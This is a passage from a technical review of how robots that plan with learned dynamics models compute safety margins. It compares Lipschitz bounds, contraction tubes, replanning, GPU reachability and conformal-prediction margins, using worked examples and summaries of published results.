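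The arm also stays still without commands, but its worst open-loop deviation was 0.142, which exceeds ε. Using ε as the margin for an open-loop run would therefore have given a false guarantee, even though the average deviation was only 0.036.

Feedback did not keep the robot close to plans that left the trusted domain. For the quadrotor's naive plans, it increased the average maximum deviation from 4.3 to 10.6. The correction is computed from the learned model, so it can push the robot in the wrong direction where the model is badly wrong.

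The results also show how loose the bound ε was. With the one-step law, the deviation after each step equals the model error during that step, so the largest deviation is the largest model error the robot encountered. ε was 12 to 17 times that error for the quadrotor, but only 8% larger for the two-dimensional system.

The arm came closest to its bound in a separate test, where it moved from below a table to above it. The largest deviation over 20 plans was 0.107, which is 4% below the bound ε, again 0.111. This is uncomfortably close for a bound that depends on a Lipschitz constant estimated from 1,696 samples in 14 dimensions. None of the 20 runs ended in a collision, but this rules out only collision rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The quadrotor flew 500 different paths around obstacles without a collision, which rules out rates above 0.6% for similar paths at the same confidence.

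### Robots with fewer controls than states

A car 10 cm to the left of its path has to turn towards the path to get closer, which creates a heading error before it reduces the position error. The total deviation may therefore grow over a single step. Chou and colleagues handle such robots with contraction theory, which Lohmiller and Slotine introduced in 1998 to study whether a system's trajectories converge towards each other.

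The theory replaces straight-line distance with a distance that shrinks all the time under feedback. For the wheeled robot driving straight at 1 m/s, let y be the sideways deviation and θ the heading deviation. For small angles, y changes at rate θ. Suppose feedback turns the robot at rate −2y − 3θ. Starting from y = 0.1 and θ = 0, the ordinary length √(y² + θ²) first rises from 0.100 to 0.101. But consider the combinations

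p = 2y + θ and s = y + θ.

Substituting the rates shows that p changes at rate −p and s at rate −2s. After t seconds, the length √(p² + s²) is therefore at most e^{−t} times its initial value, so the contraction rate λ is 1 per second.

In general, a contraction metric is a matrix M(x), which can vary with the state x, that gives a small deviation δ the length √(δᵀM(x)δ). The distance between two states is the length of the shortest curve between them. The ratio κ = √(λ_max/λ_min), where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M over the trusted domain, measures how unevenly the metric weights different directions. In the example, κ is about 6.9.

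Without model error, the metric distance between the true and nominal trajectories shrinks at rate λ. Model error pushes them apart and, as in open loop, can grow with the deviation. Chou and colleagues combine these effects in a differential inequality. Converted to ordinary distance, it gives a margin that grows no faster than

dm/dt = −(λ − κL_e) m + κ (E(z, u) + L_e w),

where E(z, u) is the error bound at the nominal point and w is the largest feedback correction to the control. The term L_e w is there because the feedback correction can also take the control farther from the data. If the correction is at most δ_u times the deviation, the bound becomes

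dm/dt = −(λ − κL_e(1 + δ_u)) m + κE(z, u).

The bracket is the contraction that remains after subtracting the growth of model error. If it is positive, the margin can't exceed κE/(λ − κL_e(1 + δ_u)) in the long run, where E is the largest bound along the plan. If it is negative, the margin grows exponentially despite the feedback.

For the wheeled robot's example controller, δ_u is about 3.6, so L_e must be below 1/(6.9 × 4.6) ≈ 0.03 per second. With L_e = 0.01 and E = 0.01, the margin levels off at about 0.10. This bound is loose because a constant model error of 0.01 would leave the robot at most 0.019 from its path. The calculation assumes that the error always acts in the direction the metric weights most, then converts back to ordinary distance in the direction the metric weights least.

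To keep the leftover contraction large, Chou and colleagues train a neural network to produce the metric and, for some systems, a second network as the controller. They fit the dynamics model first and keep it fixed while training the metric. When they trained everything together, they usually got a valid metric for a very inaccurate model.

The tube is valid only if λ, κ, δ_u and L_e are correct throughout the trusted domain. Chou and colleagues estimate them by sampling, each with 97.5% confidence. The car and the quadrotor below need five such estimates or checks. If these are independent, they all hold with probability 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88. Better tools for analysing networks could provide proofs to replace all of them except the estimate of L_e.

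### How the contraction tubes performed

Chou and colleagues simulated a car with four state coordinates, a quadrotor in a vertical plane with six, and a ten-link rope with 22. Each has only two controls. The rope's controls move its head, and the task is to drag its tail past obstacles to a target. For each of five planning methods, the table gives the number of tasks in which the robot left its computed tube.

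| Error bound and region | Car, 50 tasks | Quadrotor, 65 tasks | Rope, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over data points, inside D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside D | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside D | 0, but no plan for 19 | no plan for any | 6 |
| Largest training error, free to leave D | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Minimum over data points, free to leave D | 43 | 65 | 9 |

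Only the combination of a local error bound and a restriction to D worked on all three systems. With this combination, the worst average tracking error in any task was 0.024 for the car, 0.019 for the quadrotor and 0.028 for the rope. The method in the last row used the same formula as the one in the first, but its Lipschitz constant was an underestimate outside D. When the rope planner used the average training error instead of the local bound, the mean tracking error over the ten tasks was 18.7. The plans came too close to the edge of D, model error pushed the rope out, and the learned controller then applied large commands that made the motion unstable.

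With the reported constants, not all of these tubes stay bounded. For the quadrotor, λ is 0.09, L_e is 0.007 and κ is about 7.3, so subtracting κL_e from λ leaves a contraction rate of 0.039. Including δ_u, which is 1.96, lowers that rate to about −0.06. The computed tube therefore grows exponentially, though slowly enough for the planner to finish its tasks.

For the rope, the leftover contraction is about 0.02, so the tube is bounded, but the bound is too large to use indefinitely. The learned controller's largest correction is 0.249, which alone makes the tube level off at about 0.5. Chou and colleagues checked the contraction condition only for deviations up to 0.105. The tube would reach 0.105 after about 11 seconds even if the model had no error at the data points and the plan passed exactly through them.

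Contraction also has to hold throughout the Euclidean ball around the plan and along the curves that define the metric distance. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) gives a simple sufficient condition. If contraction holds within a distance R of the plan, it is enough for the robot to start within R/κ of the plan. With κ = 7.3 and R = 0.5, that is about 0.07.

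Contraction also works in discrete time. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) proves that the metric distance V after one step is at most

√(1 − ρ) V + a constant for the model error,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. This is the recursion at the start of the section with q = √(1 − ρ). If ρ is 0.19, q is 0.9 and the tube levels off at ten times the constant.

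The constant keeps the tube from shrinking to zero, even when the robot is holding still at a point where its model is accurate. *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) replaces the constant with an error term that shrinks as the nominal state and control approach zero. Near zero, contraction almost entirely determines how the tube changes, so the robot can settle exactly at the target. This requires the model error to vanish at the target, which a bound of the form L_e b + e_T doesn't guarantee. For probabilistic models, *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) builds a contraction tube that contains the true trajectory with a probability the engineer chooses.

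### Replanning as occasional feedback

A robot can also follow its plan in open loop for a few steps, measure its state and replan from there. Each measurement resets the margin to the measurement error. With L_g = 1.1, ε = 0.01 and a measurement error of 0.01, the largest margin depends on how often the robot replans.

| Steps between measurements | Largest margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.077 |
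| 10 | 0.185 |
| 20 | 0.640 |

The gap beside the crate leaves 0.2 m on each side, so replanning every ten steps keeps the margin small enough. The domain check may require more frequent replanning. If the plan stays within 0.03 of the data and the data balls have a radius of 0.1, the check passes with replanning every five steps but not every ten.

Resetting the margin does not return the robot to its old path. The robot may have drifted to a place from which no safe plan exists, for example too close to the crate to turn away. Each plan should therefore end in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as a standstill, so that it can finish the old plan if it cannot find a new one. The margin must also cover the robot's movement while it computes a new plan.

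Shafa, Meng and Ornik (2025), in *Reachable Predictive Control*, use frequent replanning for a robot whose dynamics have suddenly changed, for instance through damage. The old model is useless, and the robot has only the current run in which to learn a new one. It repeats four steps:

1. Add a small perturbation to each control in turn and observe the effect. This gives an estimate of the dynamics at the current state.
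2. Compute a set of states that the robot can certainly reach within a short time.
3. Choose a waypoint from that set, close to the desired path.
4. Steer towards the waypoint, then start again from the new state.

Shafa and colleagues assume that the true dynamics have the form f(x) + G(x)u and that they know Lipschitz constants for f and G near the current state. The guaranteed reachable set in the second step contains only the states that *every* system matching the measured values and these constants can reach, so it lies inside the true reachable set. An over-approximation would instead contain the states that *any* such system could reach.

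If a waypoint is in the guaranteed set, the robot can reach it with the right controls. The planner can't use this set to show that the robot will miss the crate, because the true set extends beyond it. For that, the planner needs an over-approximation.

To compute a set inside the guaranteed one, Shafa and colleagues replace the unknown system with a simpler one:

rate of change = a + (b − c × distance from the starting state) × u

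Here a is the drift at the starting state, b is the effect the controls are sure to have there in any direction, and c is the sum of the two Lipschitz constants. The guaranteed effect weakens with distance because the dynamics may have changed for the worse. With no drift, the robot can certainly get as far as

(b/c)(1 − e^{−cT})

in a time T. For b = 1, c = 3 and T = 0.1, values that match one of their simulations, this is 0.086. If the controls have an effect of 1 in every direction at the start and become stronger with distance instead, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of (b/c)(e^{cT} − 1) ≈ 0.117. The true reach is somewhere between these numbers. At T = 1 they are 0.32 and 6.4, so the method needs short horizons.

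In simulation, a vehicle with a delicate load had to avoid obstacles and keep its speed between 2.2 and 2.8 m/s on dirt, gravel and grass. The algorithm received the Lipschitz constants but not the vehicle's equations or the rolling resistance. The vehicle reached its goal without a collision and stayed within its speed limits. To choose a direction, the algorithm predicted motion five horizons ahead, assuming that the constants and local dynamics would stay about the same, so this longer prediction had no guarantee.

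Each horizon lasted 0.1 seconds, and Shafa and colleagues report about 0.081 seconds of computation per round. If the computer starts only when it receives a new measurement, a vehicle moving at 2.5 m/s travels about 0.2 m before the result is ready, which is the entire clearance beside the crate.

### Closed-loop sets in real time

Chou and colleagues' planner took between one and nine minutes per plan on average, too long to replan while the robot moves. Two papers from 2026 use graphics processors (GPUs) to compute reachable sets for neural network models much faster.

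Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, handle systems whose dynamics model and controller are both neural networks. They bound a network's output between two parallel linear functions of its input. The resulting set is a linear image of the starting set plus a box for the approximation error, so it tracks which deviations occur together, much as a zonotope does. For motion between control updates, they use polynomials plus a box for the remaining error.

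For six quadrotors with 72 state coordinates in total, computing reachable sets for 100 steps took 0.20 seconds. In the position coordinates, the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces tightens the reachable sets, and a GPU can process the pieces in parallel. On a benchmark, using eight pieces reduced the volume from 92 to 28 and increased the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

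Closed-loop sets remained difficult to compute over long horizons. When Shen and Chou made the horizon five times longer for a quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed set became infinitely large in 42% of the trials without splitting and 24% with it. This can happen even if the robot is stable, because the enclosure adds a little excess at each step and later steps enlarge that excess.

Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, design the feedback and the plan together. They approximate the model near the nominal trajectory by a linear one, for which the deviation at step k is a sum over earlier disturbances:

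x_k − z_k = Φ_{k,0} d_0 + Φ_{k,1} d_1 + … + Φ_{k,k−1} d_{k−1}

The matrix Φ_{k,j} gives the remaining effect of disturbance d_j at step k. In system level synthesis, we design the feedback by choosing these matrices. An optimiser can then search for feedback that shrinks the effects of old disturbances in the directions that matter for safety. If each disturbance lies in a zonotope, the tube is a sum of zonotopes.

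The disturbances include the error of the linear approximation. For the wheeled robot, replacing sin θ with θ changes the sideways movement in one step by about 0.4 mm at a heading of 0.3 radians. This error and the width of the tube depend on each other, so the program updates them in turn until they are consistent.

Ignoring the linearisation error can invalidate the tube. Fang and colleagues tested this on a neural network model of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. Simulated runs left the tube when the calculation omitted the error. Including the error made the tube about twice as wide, and every run stayed inside.

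They also compared their tubes with those of a contraction method on a quadrotor flying among obstacles. Over 40 steps, their tubes covered 91% less area, and the quadrotor could take a more direct route. They attribute the difference to the contraction method needing a proof that holds over the entire state space, while theirs needs one only near a single trajectory. In another test, their tubes stayed narrow over 7,500 steps, or 20 m of flight.

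| System | State coordinates | Time per iteration | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 7 | 15 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 20 ms | 150 ms |
| Eight coupled quadrotors | 96 | 88 ms | 100 ms |
| Neural model of block pushing | 5 | 762 ms | 1,000 ms |

Every iteration fits within one time step, but iterations with the neural network model take nearly the whole step, even though that model has the fewest coordinates. A plan can take several iterations to converge, so a robot running one iteration per step may act on a plan that has not yet converged.

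Neither paper's guarantee covers the difference between the learned model and the real robot. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and Fang and colleagues state that they don't formally account for learning error. Both papers suggest adding error bounds calibrated on data, as conformalized system level synthesis does. A Lipschitz bound could serve the same purpose, because the method of Fang and colleagues already accepts a bounded disturbance at each step. The engineer would enlarge that disturbance by ε in every coordinate and check that the whole tube, including the corrected controls, stays inside the trusted domain.

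## How do margins measured on whole trajectories compare?

The margins so far start with an error bound for one step and extend it over later steps. An engineer can instead run plans on the real robot, record how far it strays from each one, and use one of the larger deviations as the margin for the next plan. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing which deviation to use, and it requires no Lipschitz constant.

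### A margin from nineteen runs

Let α be the failure probability the engineer will accept. Split conformal prediction then works as follows:

1. Fit the model to one set of data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Draw n new planning problems, plan each one with the model, and run the plans in open loop.
3. For each run, record a score, which is the largest distance between the true and nominal states at any step.
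4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the margin.

The word "split" refers to keeping the data for fitting separate from the data for calibration.

Suppose the wheeled robot makes 19 runs, with these scores in millimetres:

31, 38, 42, 47, 51, 55, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74, 79, 83, 88, 94, 101, 112, 128, 310

For a 90% target, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is 128 mm. The gap beside the crate stays open, with a 0.14 m corridor for the robot's centre.

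The proof is a counting argument. If the next run comes from the same source as the first 19, the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds 128 mm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. The argument doesn't depend on how steep the model error is or how many dimensions the state has. At ten seconds a run, the calibration takes about three minutes of driving, compared with at least 26 hours to reach a dispersion of 0.1 over the robot's full trusted domain.

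For a 95% target, the margin is the 19th score, 310 mm, which comes from the one run that crossed the slippery patch. This margin closes the gap. For any higher target, the rank is 20, but there are only 19 scores, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin for a target of 1 − α requires at least (1 − α)/α runs, which is 99 for a 99% target and 999 for 99.9%.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. If the 19 runs go unusually well, the margin will be too small to cover 90% of later runs. A margin chosen this way has about an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80% of them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead gives a guarantee for the particular calibration set the engineer has, and accounts separately for the probability that calibration fails. This requires independent scores and usually more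 runs. If the engineer uses the largest of n scores as the margin, the probability that it covers less than 90% of future runs is at most 0.9ⁿ, so 95% confidence requires at least 29 runs.

### Why the score has to cover every plan

The planner uses the margin to choose a plan, which can break exchangeability. With a 128 mm margin, the robot may take a longer way around the crate than in any calibration run, and stray farther. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* also warns that new margins can change how the robots behave and therefore how their future scores are distributed.

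Natraj and colleagues avoid this with a score that doesn't depend on which plan the planner picks. For a planning problem M, it is

R(M) = the largest ‖x_t − z_t‖ at any step t, over all control sequences that solve M according to the model.

Let q be the conformal margin computed from these scores. The proof has three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − α, a new problem drawn from the same distribution has R(M) ≤ q.
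2. A plan that solves the problem with inflated obstacles and a shrunken goal also solves the original problem according to the model. It is therefore one of the sequences that R(M) covers.
3. The robot therefore stays within q of that plan, avoids the real obstacles and ends in the real goal.

No one can run every control sequence that solves a problem, so Natraj and colleagues approximate the score with ten sequences per problem, all from a sampling-based planner. With 100 calibration problems, that makes 1,000 runs for each system they test. The calibration plans have no margin, so a real robot would need to make these runs in an open space, with the obstacles existing only in the planner's map.

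The approximation weakens the proof because the planner draws the new plan under tighter constraints than the ten calibration plans, and one of the untested sequences may stray farther than those ten did. The guarantee would still hold if the planner drew the new plan in the same way as the ten, because a margin that covers all ten also covers any one of them.

### The car and the quadrotor

Each test problem is set in a square with sides of 25 units, containing five round obstacles with radii between 1 and 3. The goal is a circle of radius 5 whose centre is at least 15 units from the start.

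The first system is a car that turns exactly as commanded but drives 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% slower than its model predicts. Its true path is therefore a smaller copy of the planned one, and its deviation at any moment is the same percentage of its planned distance from the start. Every plan must end at least 10 units from the start, so for the slowest car, every score is at least 2, and so is the margin at every target level.

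The second system is the quadrotor used earlier to show how a margin affects safety. It has six state coordinates, and Natraj and colleagues trained its neural network model on flights without the random disturbances present in the tests.

For both systems, the robot stayed within the margin at least as often as the target required. On the quadrotor, about 80% of returned plans succeeded at a 30% target and 100% succeeded at a 90% target. Without a margin, about 55% succeeded. The planner solved fewer problems at higher targets, but Natraj and colleagues describe the drop for the car as moderate.

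The margin has to cover ten plans at once, which helps explain why a 30% target gave such good results. If the ten deviations on each problem were independent, a margin that covered all ten with probability 0.3 would cover any single one with probability 0.3^(1/10) ≈ 0.89. It also helps that a robot can leave its tube without hitting anything.

These success rates cover only returned plans, whereas the 90% guarantee is an average over all problems. If the planner solves 60% of the problems, and those include all of the 10% on which the margin is too small, up to about 17% (0.1/0.6) of the returned plans could fail. The experiment shows no sign of this, but it used only 100 test problems per target. Even 100 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

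### What each guarantee covers

If its constants are right, a Lipschitz margin holds for every plan that passes the domain check, even one an adversary picked. With a conformal margin, the engineer chooses the share of problems it holds for but doesn't know which problems those are. Suppose 8% of the robot's tasks take it across the slippery patch, and a 90% margin fails on all of them but holds everywhere else. The guarantee is still met, since 92% of runs stay inside the margin, but a robot whose daily route crosses the patch leaves its tube every day.

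A conformal tube is also not an over-approximation of the reachable set, because it contains only most runs and its margin doesn't depend on how far the others stray. In the example with 19 runs, the 90% margin would still be 128 mm if the largest score were 3 m instead of 310 mm. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) distinguishes covering most of the probability from getting the shape of the reachable set right, which requires further conditions on the dynamics and on how the samples are spread.

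The conformal guarantee can also fail when the problems change. Suppose one calibration run in 20 crossed the slippery patch, and the margin fails only there, so it covers 95% of runs. If someone moves the crate and half of all routes now cross the patch, coverage falls to 50%, even though the model, the robot and the floor are unchanged. A valid Lipschitz bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often the robot visits each place. If the floor changes, for example because someone spills oil, both margins can fail.

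Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, prove that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable when the data are isolated one-step measurements. The proof relies on the kind of hidden spike that can defeat a slope estimate. At one unsampled state on the plan's route, the spike moves the robot a distance a farther than expected in one version of the true dynamics, and a less far in another. A tube that contains both outcomes has to reach at least a from its centre. If nothing limits how fast the error can change, a can be as large as anyone likes. A planner can therefore have at most two of these three things:

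- a tube that is valid for every system consistent with the data,
- a tube of finite width,
- no assumption about the error away from the data.

A Lipschitz constant gives up the last one. Calibration gives up the first, because it only promises to be right for most runs.

### When the plan leaves the data

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested both compromises on fixed control sequences for a simulated point mass and a simulated vehicle with six state coordinates. Their calibrated bound was a single limit on the one-step error, fitted to all the data and then carried forward. The experiment therefore tests calibration away from the data, but not scores from whole trajectories. Their Lipschitz method, ForeReach, computes zonotopes from a given Lipschitz bound on the model error. It does not certify a plan whose tube leaves the trusted domain or comes too close to an obstacle.

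For the point mass, the calibrated method certified every plan that entered a region without data. None of its tubes contained the true trajectory, and half of the plans it certified led to a collision. ForeReach certified none of these plans.

The vehicle results show what more data did for each method.

| One-step measurements | Calibrated tube contains the true trajectory, plans away from the data | ForeReach certifies the plan, safe plans near the data |
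|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 49% |
| 400 | 4.5% | 98% |

More data made the calibrated tubes worse for plans away from the data. All the measurements came from one corridor, so adding more narrowed the tubes without adding any information about where those plans went. With 400 measurements, ForeReach still rejected every such plan, about 95% of them because the tube left the trusted domain and the rest because it came too close to an obstacle.

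A wrong Lipschitz constant was just as dangerous. In one test, the true constant was about 32 times the declared value. The error was flat wherever it was measured, so no pair of measurements contradicted the declared value. ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle. On a similar error function, three slope estimators, including one like that of Knuth and colleagues, returned a Lipschitz constant of zero.

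A conformal margin is easier to check in service than a Lipschitz constant. Each finished run shows whether the robot stayed within the margin, so an engineer can compare the failure rate with the target. A Lipschitz constant can be wrong for years without any effect, until the robot reaches a steep region that the samples missed.

### Margins that grow along the plan

Natraj and colleagues use one radius for the whole plan, so the margin for the slowest car is at least 2 units from the first step onward. Yet the starting position is known exactly, and the car is only 0.2 units off course when the plan puts it 1 unit from the start. If the car starts within 2 units of an obstacle, the planner must report failure before the car moves.

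*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) lets the margin vary while keeping one score per run. It divides the deviation at each step by σ_k, the typical deviation for that step estimated from training data, and uses the largest ratio as the score. If the conformal quantile is q, the margin at step k is qσ_k. For example, if the wheeled robot's typical deviation grows by 2 mm per step and q is 1.3, the margin is 26 mm after ten steps and 260 mm after 100. A robot that passes the crate on its tenth step can use the gap, which a fixed radius of 260 mm would close. A poor choice of σ_k makes the margins larger than necessary at some steps, but the guarantee still holds because the calibration runs are scored with the same σ_k.

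Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated cars and a tractor with a trailer, which had to park using camera images. They recorded no collisions or other violations in 288 trials, whereas 34.4% of the tractor's trials were unsafe without the safety check. However, the proof covers only a plan that runs to the end without replanning, and the vehicles replanned as they drove. Kim and colleagues also note that the guarantee doesn't hold for all the candidate plans at once. Applying it to the plan that the planner keeps requires assuming that this plan resembles the calibration runs.

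*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate set for each step and uses feedback policies instead of fixed control sequences. The simplest way to combine the steps is a union bound, which divides the total failure probability among them. With 50 steps and a total of 10%, each step gets 0.2%, so a finite margin requires at least 499 calibration runs. With the paper's 1,000 calibration runs, the margin at each step would be the second-largest deviation recorded at that step.

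Ma and colleagues also tried weighting the steps. They used 100 of the runs to choose weights that keep the overall score small and the other 900 for calibration. This usually gave about the same result as the union bound, and it did worse on one quadrotor task. They explain that their trained systems have similar error bounds at every step, which leaves little for the weights to improve. For a pole balanced on a cart, their method verified safety with high probability over at least 50 steps, while none of the policies they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20.

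Their final probability also covers the choice of starting state. They draw N starting states, count the share whose sets are all safe, and compute

(share − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ),

where δ allows for an unlucky draw. With their values of N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result can't exceed 83%, even if every starting state passes.

The formula multiplies by 1 − α because the theorem assumes that the sets are reliable for *every* starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average, so the failures may all be among the starting states that passed. To allow for this, the engineer has to subtract α instead. If half the starting states pass and α = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40 instead of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, ignoring the allowances for δ.

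For linear systems, one set of measured deviations can serve every plan. Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, study linear systems with feedback and random disturbances. In these systems, the plan doesn't appear in the equation for the deviation, so changing the plan doesn't change how the deviations are distributed. They use recorded trajectories to learn a set of possible probability distributions for the deviation at each step, and the planner checks each candidate path against the worst of them. Their safety limit applies to each step separately, so a 1% risk at each of 50 steps could add up to 50% over the whole path.

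### Calibrating single steps and carrying them forward

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) combines the two approaches. It calibrates one-step errors instead of whole runs and carries the resulting bounds forward. Because the bounds depend on the state and control, the planner can distinguish regions where the model is accurate from those where it is not, and the robot may temporarily leave the trusted domain.

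A neural network first predicts the likely size and shape of the model error at each point of the plan as an ellipsoid. Conformal prediction then scales this ellipsoid. Calibration points near the plan count for more, with a weight of

w_i = ρ^(distance from the planned state and control to data point i),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. The point on the plan itself has weight 1 and an unknown score, which the method treats as infinite. The planner then uses system level synthesis to design feedback that keeps the effect of these errors small.

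The horizon is 15 steps and the total failure probability is 10%, so each step is allowed a failure probability of 1/150. The ellipsoid is finite only if the weights of the calibration points add up to at least 149. If every calibration point is far enough away to have a weight of 0.1, reaching that total takes 1,490 points. In places with little data, the ellipsoid becomes infinite, which is safe but useless.

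The weights don't remove the problem of distribution shift, so the guarantee subtracts two further terms. One covers the difference between the errors at the data points and those at the plan. The other covers the width of the tube, since the robot will not be exactly on its plan. To limit both, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that

(difference between the error distributions at two points) ≤ constant × (distance between the points).

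This is a Lipschitz condition on the distribution of the error instead of on the error itself, so the engineer again has to know a constant that the data can't confirm.

The condition also fits poorly with the deterministic dynamics that the paper starts from. It compares the error distributions at two points by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In a deterministic system, the error at each point is a single number. If the errors at two points are 2.0 mm and 2.1 mm, the distance is therefore 1, however close the points are. The condition makes more sense when random disturbances make the error at each point vary.

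Huang, Zhang and colleagues calculated the guarantee for their six-coordinate vehicle, using fixed plans, a simpler estimate of the ellipsoid's shape and no data from the run itself. The bounds were infinite with 100 or fewer calibration points. With 400 they were finite, but the limit on the failure probability was about 31, and any limit above 1 is meaningless. Of that 31, 0.1 was the failure probability the engineer had chosen, and the rest came in nearly equal parts from the two extra terms.

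The method nevertheless performed well in simulation. In one test, a car had to cross a band without training data, where the steering and acceleration behaved differently. The method completed all ten runs, while planning without a margin failed in two and a version with a round, constant-size error bound failed in one. On a quadcopter with 12 state coordinates, the method succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four without a margin. The robot replanned at every step and added each new error to its calibration data, so it learned about the unfamiliar region while crossing it. But replanning weakens the guarantee, because each new plan adds at least 1/150 to the upper limit on the failure probability. That limit reaches 1 after 150 steps even if both extra terms are zero.

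### Gaussian-process error bounds

A Gaussian process can also bound the error at each point, by a multiple of its predicted standard deviation. Suppose the model error typically has a size of 10 mm and varies over a length of 0.2 m. For the most common type of Gaussian process and a single exact measurement, the standard deviation at distance d is

10 mm × √(1 − exp(−d²/0.2²)).

The bound is 4.7 mm at 0.1 m from the measurement and almost 10 mm at 0.5 m. Close to the data it grows roughly in proportion to distance, as a Lipschitz bound does, but farther away it levels off.

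The Gaussian-process bound levels off, which keeps the reachable sets small but relies on the assumed error size being right everywhere. With a multiple of three, the bound never exceeds 30 mm, so it is too small on the slippery patch if the robot has never driven there, because the error there is 50 mm. The engineer has to supply the error's typical size and length scale, much as the method of Sangeerth and colleagues needs a smoothness limit. In tests by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, Gaussian-process bounds either failed to contain true trajectories away from the data or were too wide to certify the safe plans near the data.

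Gaussian processes handle measurement noise better than a raw Lipschitz bound because they average repeated measurements. If each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 2 mm, 100 measurements at one point reduce the uncertainty about the error there to about 0.2 mm. The Lipschitz bound adds the largest possible noise however many measurements there are. Averaging reduces only measurement noise, so the margin still has to include the effect of gusts on the robot at every step.

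Computing reachable sets over many steps is harder than computing them for one, because after the first step the input is a set of states rather than a single state. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) lists two common approximations: replacing the model with a linear one near the plan, and keeping only the mean and spread of the state. Its own method draws a finite number of complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process, simulates the robot with each, and uses the simulations to build a set that contains the true trajectory with a chosen probability. Each function's error is the same whenever the robot returns to the same state and control, as real model error is.

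In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) use a statistical model of this kind to check a learning controller's commands before the robot carries them out. A command passes if the robot could still follow a backup plan to a known safe region afterwards, allowing for a tube around the plan that widens at each step. They chose this approach partly because Lipschitz-based estimates of the uncertainty "can be prohibitively large". Each step of the backup plan must also stay in regions where the model's uncertainty is below a preset limit.
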